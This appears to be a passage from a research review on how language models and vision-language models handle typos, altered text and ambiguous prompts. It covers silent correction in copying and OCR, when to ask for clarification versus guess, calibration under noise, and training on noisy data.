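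In a similar reply about the Sagrada Família, GPT-4 placed the church in Barcelona and named Gaudí as its designer, which corrected the mistake and answered the question. Hagendorff and colleagues counted such replies as correct.

The riddle experiment did not allow this, because its prompt required one definitive answer and replies with more than one got no credit for accuracy. The 50.7% score measures how often models chose an acceptable answer when they had to commit to one, not how often they would have pointed out the resemblance if allowed to.

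For the function "maxProfit", the model could put its assumption in a comment above the code, explaining that the function returns the maximum because its name conflicts with the description. The user could then correct a wrong guess before running the program.

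## Silent correction in copying and transcription

When a user asks for an exact copy of a text, the model should reproduce the text as received, including any errors. If a sentence contains "prios", the copy should too, even if the author obviously meant "priors". Any change is an error, even if it makes the text more fluent. The familiar answer to an altered riddle can be a reasonable guess, because the user may have misquoted the original, but that possibility does not justify changing a text the user wants copied exactly.

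Copying also requires no arithmetic or outside knowledge, so problem difficulty cannot explain the mistakes. A model can still miscopy for reasons unrelated to its prior, for example by skipping a line. Errors are therefore evidence of silent correction only if they tend to replace the original text with more common text.

### Resisting Correction and Memo Trap

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). In two of the 11 winning tasks, an instruction conflicts with familiar text.

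Resisting Correction prompts the model to repeat its input and gives examples of sentences repeated word for word. The final sentence to repeat contains something odd, such as a typo or a changed word in a famous quotation. One such sentence is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt includes the copy through "follow", and the test compares the probabilities the model assigns to "prios" and "priors" as the next word.

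Memo Trap asks for a sentence that starts like a well-known saying but ends differently. One item asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The test compares "heavy" with the usual ending, "fonder". The task creates the same conflict as copying, although it isn't a copying task, because the prompt requires something different from what often appeared in the model's training data.

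On Resisting Correction, small models usually repeated the unusual word, and larger ones failed more often. Accuracy began to recover at the largest sizes in four model families, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest. Accuracy fell more steeply in two families that had extra training to follow instructions or act as an assistant. On Memo Trap, most families got steadily worse with size. Both versions of GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored below every GPT-3 model.

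McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. A model that predicts text better has learned more precisely which words go together, so it assigns a lower probability to an odd word. However, the tests compare only two possible next words, and a model that gives "fonder" a higher probability could still continue the sentence past "fonder" and end it with "heavy".

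*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, on both tasks, varying how long each model reasoned before answering. On Resisting Correction, all three became more accurate with longer reasoning. On Memo Trap, o4-mini and o3 also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate with extended reasoning than without it, and lengthening the reasoning further made little difference.

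This experiment varied the length of reasoning, not the size of the model, so it does not show whether larger models still copy less faithfully. It does suggest that reasoning can help when the instruction states exactly what to do. But reasoning often made results worse on altered puzzles, perhaps because most of those prompts contained nothing to confirm that the unusual wording was deliberate.

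### Losing one's place

Current models make many copying errors unrelated to common words. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of only two symbols, from 128 to about 4,100 symbols long. They also asked the models to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three failed on many inputs, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%.

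In another test, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied the whole string correctly less often when more of the repeated blocks were left unchanged.

They explain this by contrasting two ways to copy. A model can keep track of its position and fetch the matching symbol from the input. Or it can take the last few symbols it wrote, find the same sequence in the input and copy whatever comes next. The second method fails when a sequence occurs more than once. In 011001100111, for example, "011" occurs three times, followed twice by 0 and once by 1. Attention patterns in a small transformer that Wen and colleagues trained suggest that it used a mixture of both methods.

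Their remedy supports this explanation. They gave each token a row number and a column number, so that when the copy starts on a new line, every symbol has the same column number as its original. After training on copying tasks, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this numbering copied much more accurately than the leading models. Qwen3-8B, which has the usual numbering, still failed after training on the same two-symbol data.

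When copying an almost perfectly regular string, a model might silently correct a stray symbol to fit the surrounding pattern. A score that counts only perfect copies does not distinguish this error from one caused by the model losing its place in the string.

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested more practical material. The models had to find and reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, as well as random strings resembling security keys. The table shows how often three small models copied the text exactly.

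| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 68% | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Ministral-8B | 19% | 41% | 96% | 43% |

Contracts were the hardest text to copy for all three commercial models in the study. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three, reproduced only 56% of the contract passages exactly. If a pull towards common text had caused most of the errors, random keys should have been the hardest, because they look least like ordinary writing. The contract task also required choosing the right clauses and placing them in a structured format, and additional training on such tasks raised scores on it to between 90% and 99%. Much of the difficulty was therefore probably in the format and in knowing where to start and stop.

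Zhang and colleagues found two main types of error. Sometimes the model wrote a wrong token in the middle of a passage, and sometimes it continued past the end. Both types occurred mostly where the model was close to undecided. For each position, they calculated a margin:

margin = score of the correct source token − highest score of any other token

The margin was large for most correctly copied tokens and close to zero where errors occurred. Adjusting the scores at these uncertain points raised the average rate of exact copies from 52% to 70%.

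An error in the middle of a passage is not necessarily a correction either. When copying one random key, a model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". This made the text less common, since "IPv" appears in the names of internet standards such as IPv4. Neither copying study measured how many errors made the text more common, so neither shows how much silent correction contributes to copying errors.

### Page images with deliberate errors

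Transcribing an image is also copying, but the system has to recognise the letters first. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies characters with little or no knowledge of the language. Many organisations now instead use vision-language models (VLMs), which are LLMs that also accept images.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether these models transcribe errors faithfully. They took 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters in each, and turned the result into a clean page image. The altered text served as the answer key. They used three kinds of change, shown here on the word "standard":

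| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Scramble the letters, usually keeping the first and last | sdanartd |
| Replace letters with similar-looking ones | stsndord |
| Replace letters at random | xkpmewqi |

They altered only words of at least four letters and left numbers alone. They did not scramble the Chinese texts, because Chinese has no spaces between words. Some look-alike changes, such as "rn" for "m", are almost impossible to distinguish at normal reading size, so errors on those words may be misreadings rather than rewriting. Scrambled words test rewriting better.

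The 15 systems were eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialised in OCR and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. The general-purpose models were asked to extract all the text from the image and output nothing else. This prompt did not mention errors or require an exact copy, so correcting a misspelling did not violate it.

The main measure was word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words missing + words added) / words in the answer key

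On English pages, the altered words raised this rate by at most 0.7 percentage points for the traditional programs, 3.4 points for the specialised VLMs and 6.9 points for the general-purpose VLMs.

### How often the models restored the original word

To separate rewriting from misreading, Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on scrambled words by how close they were to the altered text and whether they matched the original word. Rewriting accounted for 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors and 59% of olmOCR-2-7B's. Lee and colleagues report these figures as shares of the altered words, but the categories add up to 100% without including correct transcriptions, and they measured Qwen3.5-4B's error rate on scrambled words elsewhere at only 3%.

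Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate share of all scrambled words that each system restored:

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original | Share of all scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
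| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

The systems did rewrite words, but much less often than the paper suggests. The specialised OCR model olmOCR-2-7B restored more words than several general-purpose models, so the amount of rewriting did not follow the order of the three types of system.

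Most of the additional errors were in unaltered words. Qwen3.5-4B got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.18% of the intact words wrong on pages that also contained scrambled ones. More than nine in ten words on those pages were intact, so intact words accounted for about 90% of its errors. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on intact words was 7.3 times its rate on clean pages, while the ratio for the traditional programs never exceeded 2.7.

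Systems that rewrote more also tended to make more errors on intact words, and Lee and colleagues suggest that both problems have the same cause. They did not sort these errors by type, so the errors could be replacements, misreadings or omissions. A rise in word error rate mainly reflects errors on intact words and is a poor measure of how often a model corrects a misspelling.

### Short words and internal similarity

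Lee and colleagues also highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name it. The model restored the original for 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with look-alike letters, but for none of the random strings. The rate for scrambled words is about four times that in full-page transcription, perhaps because a question about a single word makes the model more likely to identify the word instead of copying its letters.

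The model restored between 8% and 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. Lee and colleagues describe this as a sharp cutoff, but the model restored only about 20 of the 409 words overall, and the true rate for words of eight or more letters could still be about 2%.

Models restored longer words less often than shorter ones, even though the experiments on scrambled text showed that longer words are usually easier to identify from their letters. This suggests that models do not always replace a word they can recover. Scrambling a five-letter word often swaps just two letters, because only three can move, and this is easier to miss than the scrambling of a longer word.

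They also compared the model's internal vectors for the clean and scrambled versions of each page. The vectors were almost identical up to layer 12 of 36, then diverged. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of words whose vectors were most similar in the final layer. The model restored nearly one in five of the roughly 100 words in that quarter.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model rewrites a corrupted word when the word's vector stays close to that of the clean version. The link is strong, but similarity in the final layer is partly a measure of the outcome itself, as it was with damaged number sequences.

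The attention results also don't clearly show that the model detected the errors it corrected. Lee and colleagues infer that it did because, on average, it gave up to twice as much attention to a scrambled word as to the clean one. But that average includes the many words that the model transcribed correctly. The group that contained almost all the restored words received slightly less attention than the others, so the model may have missed the errors in those words.

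Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, found a clearer role for attention when models read signs in photographs. When they changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", models still answered with the original words. They compared the layers of two models and found that layers directing more attention to the text were less likely to favour the wrong word. Feeding information from the layer that attended most to the text into the final layer improved results on their own test by about 4%. This small gain gives some causal support for the idea that attention to the text helps models read it correctly.

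### Gemini-3-Flash

A strong language prior does not make rewriting inevitable. Gemini-3-Flash is almost certainly better at predicting text than the four-billion-parameter models that rewrote more, yet it restored none of the scrambled words and made about as few errors on them as Tesseract. Lee and colleagues attribute rewriting to the strength of a system's language prior and treat Gemini-3-Flash as an exception.

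The noisy-channel formula offers one explanation for silent correction, which is that the prior for the usual spelling outweighs the evidence from the image. Even if the prior favours "problem" over "prbolem" by a million to one, a system should keep "prbolem" if the image favours that spelling by more than a million to one. A model that reads letters very reliably can therefore have a strong prior and still transcribe errors faithfully.

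Training may also matter. Gemini-2.5-Flash got about as many scrambled words wrong as GPT-5.4-mini, but only 2% of its errors restored the original word, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4-mini. Sharper reading alone would not explain this difference. Google may have trained both Gemini models to transcribe exactly, but Lee and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to the models' internals.

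The result also applies only to clear, computer-generated pages. A blurred scan provides weaker evidence about the letters, so the prior would have more influence. Even on clear pages, Gemini-3-Flash was less robust in Korean, where the altered words raised its word error rate by 1.3 to 2.1 points.

Model size did not have the consistent effect it had in most of the 2023 model families. In the Qwen3.5 family, scrambled words raised the word error rate by 1.0 point for the 2-billion-parameter model, 1.6 points for the 9-billion model and 1.4 points for the 27-billion model. An explicit instruction helped more. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing, scrambled words raised its error rate by 1.1 points instead of 2.0. The instruction also raised the error rate on clean pages from 0.3% to 0.7%, but the model still made fewer errors overall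 on pages with scrambled words.

### Historical documents

Archives need transcriptions that preserve a document's text, including its mistakes. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 OCR systems and VLMs on 175 images from noisy microfilm scans of mostly typewritten documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They instructed the systems that accepted written prompts to preserve the original spelling, punctuation, abbreviations, dates and numbers, to mark unreadable text and not to invent missing text.

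VLMs had the lowest character error rates, meaning their output needed the fewest single-character edits to match the correct transcription. The median rate was 1.7% for Qwen 3.6 with reasoning on and 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional program. But Qwen's low median did not guarantee a faithful text, and its mean was 11.2% because it failed badly on a few documents.

The VLMs corrected spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes", a misspelling of the Spanish word for "permanent". More seriously, some models replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, even though most of the original words were clearly legible. In lists of names, they sometimes added people who were not in the document. When a passage was unreadable, most of them wrote plausible words instead of marking it as unreadable, and different models wrote different words.

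Readers can rarely tell from the surrounding sentence that a name is wrong, because names have little redundancy. A wrong name also barely raises the character error rate. For example, if a model replaced "Chile" with "China" on a 2,000-character page, the two edits would add only 0.1 percentage points. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these substitutions but do not count them, so their study does not show how often they happen.

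In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) measured how unfamiliar text in Ancient Greek and Arabic affected five VLMs and two traditional OCR programs. Like Lee and colleagues, they altered the text before creating the images. The table shows the range of increases in median character error rate for the most heavily altered text.

| Change | Language | Traditional programs | VLMs |
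|---|---|---|---|
| Letters altered | Greek | 2.8 to 6.1 points | 12.6 to 42.5 points |
| Letters altered | Arabic | 2.5 to 5.7 points | 10.6 to 26.2 points |
| Words reordered | Greek | 0.0 to 0.1 points | 0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Words reordered | Arabic | −0.4 to 0.0 points | 0.0 to 1.7 points |

Changing the letters raised the error rate much more than reordering the words did, so the VLMs seem to depend more on familiar words than on familiar sentences. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the models may have struggled to read unusual letter sequences rather than repaired them, and either would raise the error rate.

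They therefore examined errors on real Greek scans and compared each token's probability with and without the image. If a wrong word is nearly as probable without the image, the model probably guessed it from the surrounding text. For olmOCR-2-7B, whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than confusions between similar letters did, which is consistent with guessing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, whole-word substitutions depended more on the image than letter confusions did. A fluent wrong word can therefore come from either a guess or a misreading of the image, and readers can't tell which from its fluency alone.

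When a language model corrected the transcription afterwards without access to the image, it significantly improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek but made six of the seven worse in Arabic. Such a model can judge only whether the text looks plausible, because it can't check the words against the page.

### Speech transcripts

A model that corrects a speech transcript usually has the same limitation, because it receives the recogniser's text but not the recording. Its task is also less clear-cut than copying, because it should fix the words the recogniser got wrong but keep everything the speaker said, including slips and unusual phrases.

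*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) gives examples of how a model can fail when it is asked only to correct a transcript and output the result. The model sometimes added an introduction, expanded the text, returned nothing or repeated one word many times. It also corrected grammar, which makes a transcript less accurate if the speaker made the mistake. The paper's proposed remedy includes a step that checks the correction against the instructions.

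One of the inputs was "where is the nist hotel". The recogniser may have mistranscribed "nearest", or "Nist" may be the hotel's name. Before considering the audio, "nearest" is much more likely, because people ask for the nearest hotel far more often than for any particular hotel with a rare name. A model that always changes "nist" to "nearest" will be right most of the time, but wrong whenever someone is looking for the Nist Hotel.

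Rare names are especially vulnerable to such corrections. A recogniser is more likely to misspell them, so a strange spelling is weak evidence that the speaker said something unusual. Rare names also have low prior probability, so a common name that sounds similar will often seem more likely. The recording could distinguish the two names if they sound different, and a list of hotels or contacts could raise the prior of the right one. Without either, a text-only corrector cannot tell an unusual name from a recognition error.

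## Deciding whether to repair, ask or take the text literally

Nobody can tell from "where is the nist hotel" alone whether "nist" is a hotel's name or a recognition error. A model's best response depends on which reading is more likely and on how serious a mistake would be.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a model's preferred reading of a prompt has probability p of being right. That reading may be a repair or the text exactly as written. Let W be the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and let Q be the cost of asking the user, which includes the user's time and the delay. If the user gives a clear answer, asking always costs Q, while guessing costs W a fraction 1 − p of the time. Asking is therefore cheaper on average when:

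(1 − p) × W > Q, or equivalently p < 1 − Q/W

The model should guess if the probability that its reading is correct is above the break-even value, 1 − Q/W, and ask if it is below. The penalties in this table are invented. The table sets the penalty for asking at 1 and assumes the model is 90% sure of its reading.

| Request | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Break-even probability |
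|---|---|---|---|
| A casual question about a film | 3 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Deleting a folder | 200 | 20 | 99.5% |
| The dose of a medicine | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.99% |

With the film question, guessing causes less trouble than asking, but the model should be almost certain before it guesses about the folder or the dose.

The two mistakes can also do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a user writes "Delete last year's backups before the audit", and there is a 10% chance that they left out "don't". Deleting the backups by mistake does 200 units of harm. Keeping them by mistake does 3, because the user only has to repeat the request. The expected harm is 20 for deleting, 2.7 for keeping and 1 for asking, so the model should ask. If nobody is available to answer, it should keep the backups, even though the user most likely wants them deleted.

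A model can also guess and state its assumption. For example, a reply about start-ups in Dubai can mention the Saudi city of Duba in case the user meant that instead. If the user can spot a wrong guess and correct it with one message, the mistake is about as much trouble as a question would have been. When W falls to Q, the break-even probability falls to zero, and guessing is always at least as good as asking. Stating the assumption helps much less when the model has deleted files, because they are gone by the time the user reads the note.

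The comparison assumes that the model detects a possible mistake and estimates p accurately. There is evidence against both assumptions.

### Noticing damage and saying so

Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested whether models notice damage in tables. They made 506 versions of 316 tables from WikiTQ, a collection of questions about tables, with one distortion in each version. Some distortions changed the contents, for example by writing "S" for "5", swapping decimal points and commas, or giving a weight in cubic centimetres. Others changed the layout, for example by moving a column down so that its values were in the wrong rows. A person could still work out the original answer in every case.

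Models often overlooked the distortion or threw out the entries that did not fit. Dutta and colleagues then warned the models in the instructions that the data table might contain distortions. The table shows accuracy when the models received the data tables as text. Claude and GPT-5.4 could also run programs.

| Model | Undistorted tables | Distorted, no warning | Distorted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
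| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75% | 55% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54% | 22% | 23% |

With the warning, the two stronger models repaired some tables that they otherwise did not, so part of their difficulty was that they assumed the table was correct. The two open models hardly benefited, so they probably lacked the ability to make the repairs. The warning helped GPT-5.4 more with altered contents (from 70% to 82%) than with altered layouts (from 61% to 67%). Even the best combination of model and settings got only 57% right when a column had moved down.

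Dutta and colleagues report the effect of the warning only on distorted tables. A model warned of damage may also change correct tables, an effect this experiment does not measure. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a prompt that prepared the model for typos lowered accuracy in every case.

The scores are also based only on the final answer. A model that fixed a misaligned column without mentioning it would get full credit, even though the user would not learn that the table was faulty. Dutta and colleagues warn about the opposite case, in which the model gives a confident wrong answer from a damaged table, which they call a silent failure. In both cases, the user cannot check what the model assumed.

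*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested what 19 open models write after an obvious error is inserted into their own output. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Each model answered 100 simple questions with 101 different replacements. Three of the 19 models then judged the replies by majority vote.

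Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in a thousand stated that the word had been substituted. Replies that mentioned the word often explained it incorrectly, for example as a typo or the model's own joke. When "doormat" replaced a word in an answer about the number of letters in the alphabet, Qwen2.5-14B suggested that it was a typo by the user, who had not typed it.

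A typo is a sensible first guess, because typos are far more common than secret edits to a model's output. Blaming the user is harder to defend, since the model could have checked the question. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, so the test is much harsher than an ordinary misspelled prompt.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln P for a token to which the model gave probability P. Surprisal rose after the substitutions in all 19 models, but the size of the rise did not match how often a model commented on the odd word. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which commented in only 13% of replies. Text after a misplaced word is harder to predict anyway, so the rise does not prove that a model had identified the problem. But it fits with Garg and Beck's finding that probes could detect damage from a model's hidden states. Those states may contain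 signs of damage even when the reply doesn't mention it.

### Confidence when the text has typos

The break-even rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested whether a model's confidence is still reliable when messages contain typing errors.

Brom and Weigang studied typed decision models, which take a message and a list of options, such as "set an alarm" or "play music", and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Software can then act on the top option if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise send the message to a person. They chose thresholds that should give at least 95% accuracy on the messages the software handles alone.

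Brom and Weigang chose thresholds from 1,000 samples of clean requests to a voice assistant, then applied each threshold to other requests, both clean and noisy. The noisy requests had typos in 10% of the words, some swapped words, and no capitals, punctuation or accents. Jev is a commercial model, and Laya is an open model that Brom and Weigang had trained further on the task.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds that missed 95%, clean | Thresholds that missed 95%, noisy |
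|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

Small losses of accuracy made almost all of Laya's thresholds miss the 95% target. This is probably because Laya was accurate enough on clean text to handle nearly every message alone and still exceed 95%. Its thresholds therefore held back very few messages, too few to make up the difference once its overall accuracy fell below 95%. Jev in Portuguese only just reached 95% on clean text, so its thresholds had to be stricter, and they held up best under noise. Thresholds that missed the target may have fallen short by only a point or so. Brom and Weigang recommend choosing the threshold on messages that resemble the real ones, including their typos.

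Typos could change Laya's decisions even when its confidence on the clean text was high. Brom and Weigang searched for the most harmful typos in 200 Portuguese messages and found that a single typo could change Laya's decision in 27.5% of them. For the decisions that typos changed, Laya's median probability on the clean text had been 0.9999. Random typos would change far fewer decisions than these worst-case ones.

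In normal use, the software has only the probability for the misspelled message. A low probability sometimes warns of an error. When "open temperature" became "open temprature", Laya's answer changed from a weather query to playing music, but its probability was only 0.33. Under most thresholds, the message would have gone to a person. But when one typo in a Portuguese question about a cat groomer led Laya to classify it as a request to play a game, the probability was 0.92, which gave no such warning.

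Some of these models also return a separate confidence score, but it does not provide a second opinion. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found in an audit of seven open models that the score is only the top probability on a different scale. For Jev, Brom and Weigang give the formula as:

confidence = (k × p − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options and p is the top probability. With two options and a top probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.90. The score adds no information about whether the message was damaged.

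Brom and Weigang also measured how many errors human review removes on 1,000 clean Portuguese messages. Sending the 100 least certain messages to a person removed 32 of Jev's 53 errors, or about one error for every three reviews. Sending the next 100 removed about one for every six. Checking the first group is therefore worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about three reviews, and checking the second if it is worth more than about six.

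### When to ask

For decades, designers of interactive software have weighed the benefit of asking a question against the burden of asking it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this idea to the researcher Eric Horvitz, whose principles recommend using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties about a user's goals while taking that burden into account.

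Research is mixed on whether models ask often enough. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that language models ask about ambiguous questions less often than people do and usually answer one interpretation. But *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people also seldom ask when an instruction is ambiguous, and that reasoning models were more likely to ask than other models. The speakers in that study often seemed to be deliberately ambiguous to save effort, so most clarifying questions might have achieved little. How often people ask is therefore a poor standard for how often a model should ask.

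A better standard is to ask only when the answer would change what the model does. In "wake me at sevn tomorow", asking whether "tomorow" means "tomorrow" would waste the user's time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* builds this standard into a training task. A model has to identify an object and can either name it or ask about one of its attributes, with a penalty of 0.1 for each question. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 and a single question always settled the matter, the model would do better to ask whenever its chance of being right was below 90%. The study left the language model unchanged and trained a small component to choose between asking and answering. This approach came closer to the right number of questions than two other training methods.

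*CLARA* (2026) describes a system that errs on the side of asking. The system handles questions about cancer genetics data and asks for clarification when different readings might give different results. In a test with freely worded questions, it asked about every question where the reading changed the result, but also about 13 where it did not. A rival system based on machine learning was more accurate overall and made far fewer needless requests for clarification, but it missed one question where the reading changed the result.

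CLARA is the better system only if the rival's one error does more harm than the extra needless questions CLARA asked. There were fewer than 13 of these, because the rival asked some needless questions too. In a medical analysis, misreading the prompt could lead the model to calculate a percentage from the wrong group of patients, and nobody would see this from the result. In a busy interface, interruptions may lead people to ignore the questions, as the CLARA study notes. The rival failed to ask a needed question only once, which is too little data to estimate reliably how often it would do so in general.

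Some tests let the model answer first and correct it afterwards. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model plays a user who has asked an ambiguous question and knows what they meant. If the answer does not match that meaning, the simulated user adds a clarifying sentence that does not give away the answer, unless the limit on clarifications has been reached. A wrong guess does fairly little harm in this setup because the simulated user can compare each answer with a written statement of the intended meaning. A real user may not notice a wrong answer, such as a percentage that covers the wrong patients.

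*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* found that people tended to carry out an action and then ask whether it was right, which the models did not do. This works well when an action is easy to undo, because the user can judge a result instead of answering an abstract question, but it would be a poor way to handle the backups.

These studies mostly concern ambiguous wording, which a model can often detect from the text. But a changed digit, such as 84 apples instead of 48, may leave no sign of the error, and a model that asked users to confirm every number would be unusable.

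### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI tells the models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate.

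OpenAI also says that when a user may have forgotten a "not", or a prompt contains contradictions that suggest a typing mistake, the model should lean towards asking for confirmation before doing anything that could have bad consequences. A possible missing "not" matters much more before a deletion than in casual conversation.

According to the same document, models should avoid trivial questions and assume that users have ordinary, reasonable goals. One reason is that people who must constantly confirm small steps may start approving everything automatically, and then a "yes" no longer shows that they considered the question.

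A model can act with less certainty when a wrong guess is easy to reverse. OpenAI also gives an example in which a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model suggests archiving them so that the user can get them back.

OpenAI has since updated the document several times. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, describes five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Such context can help a model choose between Dubai and Duba if, for example, the user has mentioned the United Arab Emirates. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*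 (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

An earlier update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The question about Moses and the ark contains such a premise.

Anthropic's general aim in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is for its model, Claude, to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and thoughtful. Helpfulness and honesty can conflict when a model corrects a prompt without telling the user.

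These documents describe goals, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully meet them. The failures with altered riddles and distorted tables also show models falling short of the guidance.

### Correcting the prompt first

Another option is to have a model correct the prompt in a separate step before answering it. *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* tested this with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. The test used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with typos in a key word of each. It included only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly before the typos were added, so accuracy without typos was 100% by design.

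GPT-3.5 answered 88.8% of the 2,458 damaged questions correctly when it received them directly. Correcting them first raised this to 92.0%, which removed about 28% of the errors. The benefit was clearest when the typo was mild or the rest of the sentence strongly suggested the missing word.

Correcting typos before answering sometimes made the answer worse when the typos were severe and the words less predictable. GPT-3.5 had to choose some word, and a wrong one could change the meaning of the question. The test's write-up suggests correcting a word only when the model is confident, and otherwise leaving the typo in place or marking the word as unknown.

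The wording of the instruction also affected how often GPT-3.5 "corrected" questions that contained no added typo. It did this less when the prompt stated that the question "may or may not" contain mistakes than when it stated only that it "may". A prompt that suggests errors are likely can therefore cause unnecessary repairs.

Zhu and colleagues also found that self-repair could help in one task and do serious harm in another. One safeguard would be to give the answering model both the original and the corrected prompt, so it can detect a wrong correction. The program could also show the correction to the user, as search engines do when they change a query.

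### Training on noisy examples

Developers can also train a model on damaged text so that its input needs fewer separate repairs. Brom and Weigang trained Laya with random noise in half of the training messages and compared it with a version that received the same training without noise. In Portuguese, the version trained without noise was 96.4% accurate on clean messages and 93.0% accurate on noisy ones. Noise training raised accuracy on noisy messages to 94.6%, recovering about half of the loss. In English, it raised accuracy on noisy messages by 0.8 points. Accuracy on clean messages did not fall in either language.

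Dutta and colleagues trained two small models on a mixture of distorted and undistorted tables. They included the undistorted tables so that the models would learn to check for damage instead of assuming it. The training examples showed the model inspecting the table, repairing any fault and then answering.

| Model | Undistorted, before | Undistorted, after | Distorted, before | Distorted, after |
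|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26% | 32% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 56% | 30% | 39% |

Gemma improved by 23 points on undistorted tables but only 9 on distorted ones, so the gap between the two widened. Much of what it learned was therefore how to answer questions about tables in general.

The effect varied by type of distortion. Gemma's accuracy rose from 50% to 95% on tables with stray characters but fell from 67% to 33% on tables with a column moved down. These figures are very uncertain because, judging by the percentages, there were only four test items of the first kind and six of the second.

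The amount of noise in training matters as well as the type. In Garg and Beck's experiment with number sequences, training on very heavily damaged input reduced accuracy on clean input.

None of these experiments tested text that was unusual but correct, so good results on the clean messages and tables do not show that the models would take a strange name or an altered riddle literally. Training that always rewards the familiar reading of a damaged prompt could strengthen models' tendency to replace unusual text. Researchers could check for this by including pairs of near-identical prompts in training and testing, such as one where "nist" is a recognition error and another where a list of hotels includes the Nist Hotel.
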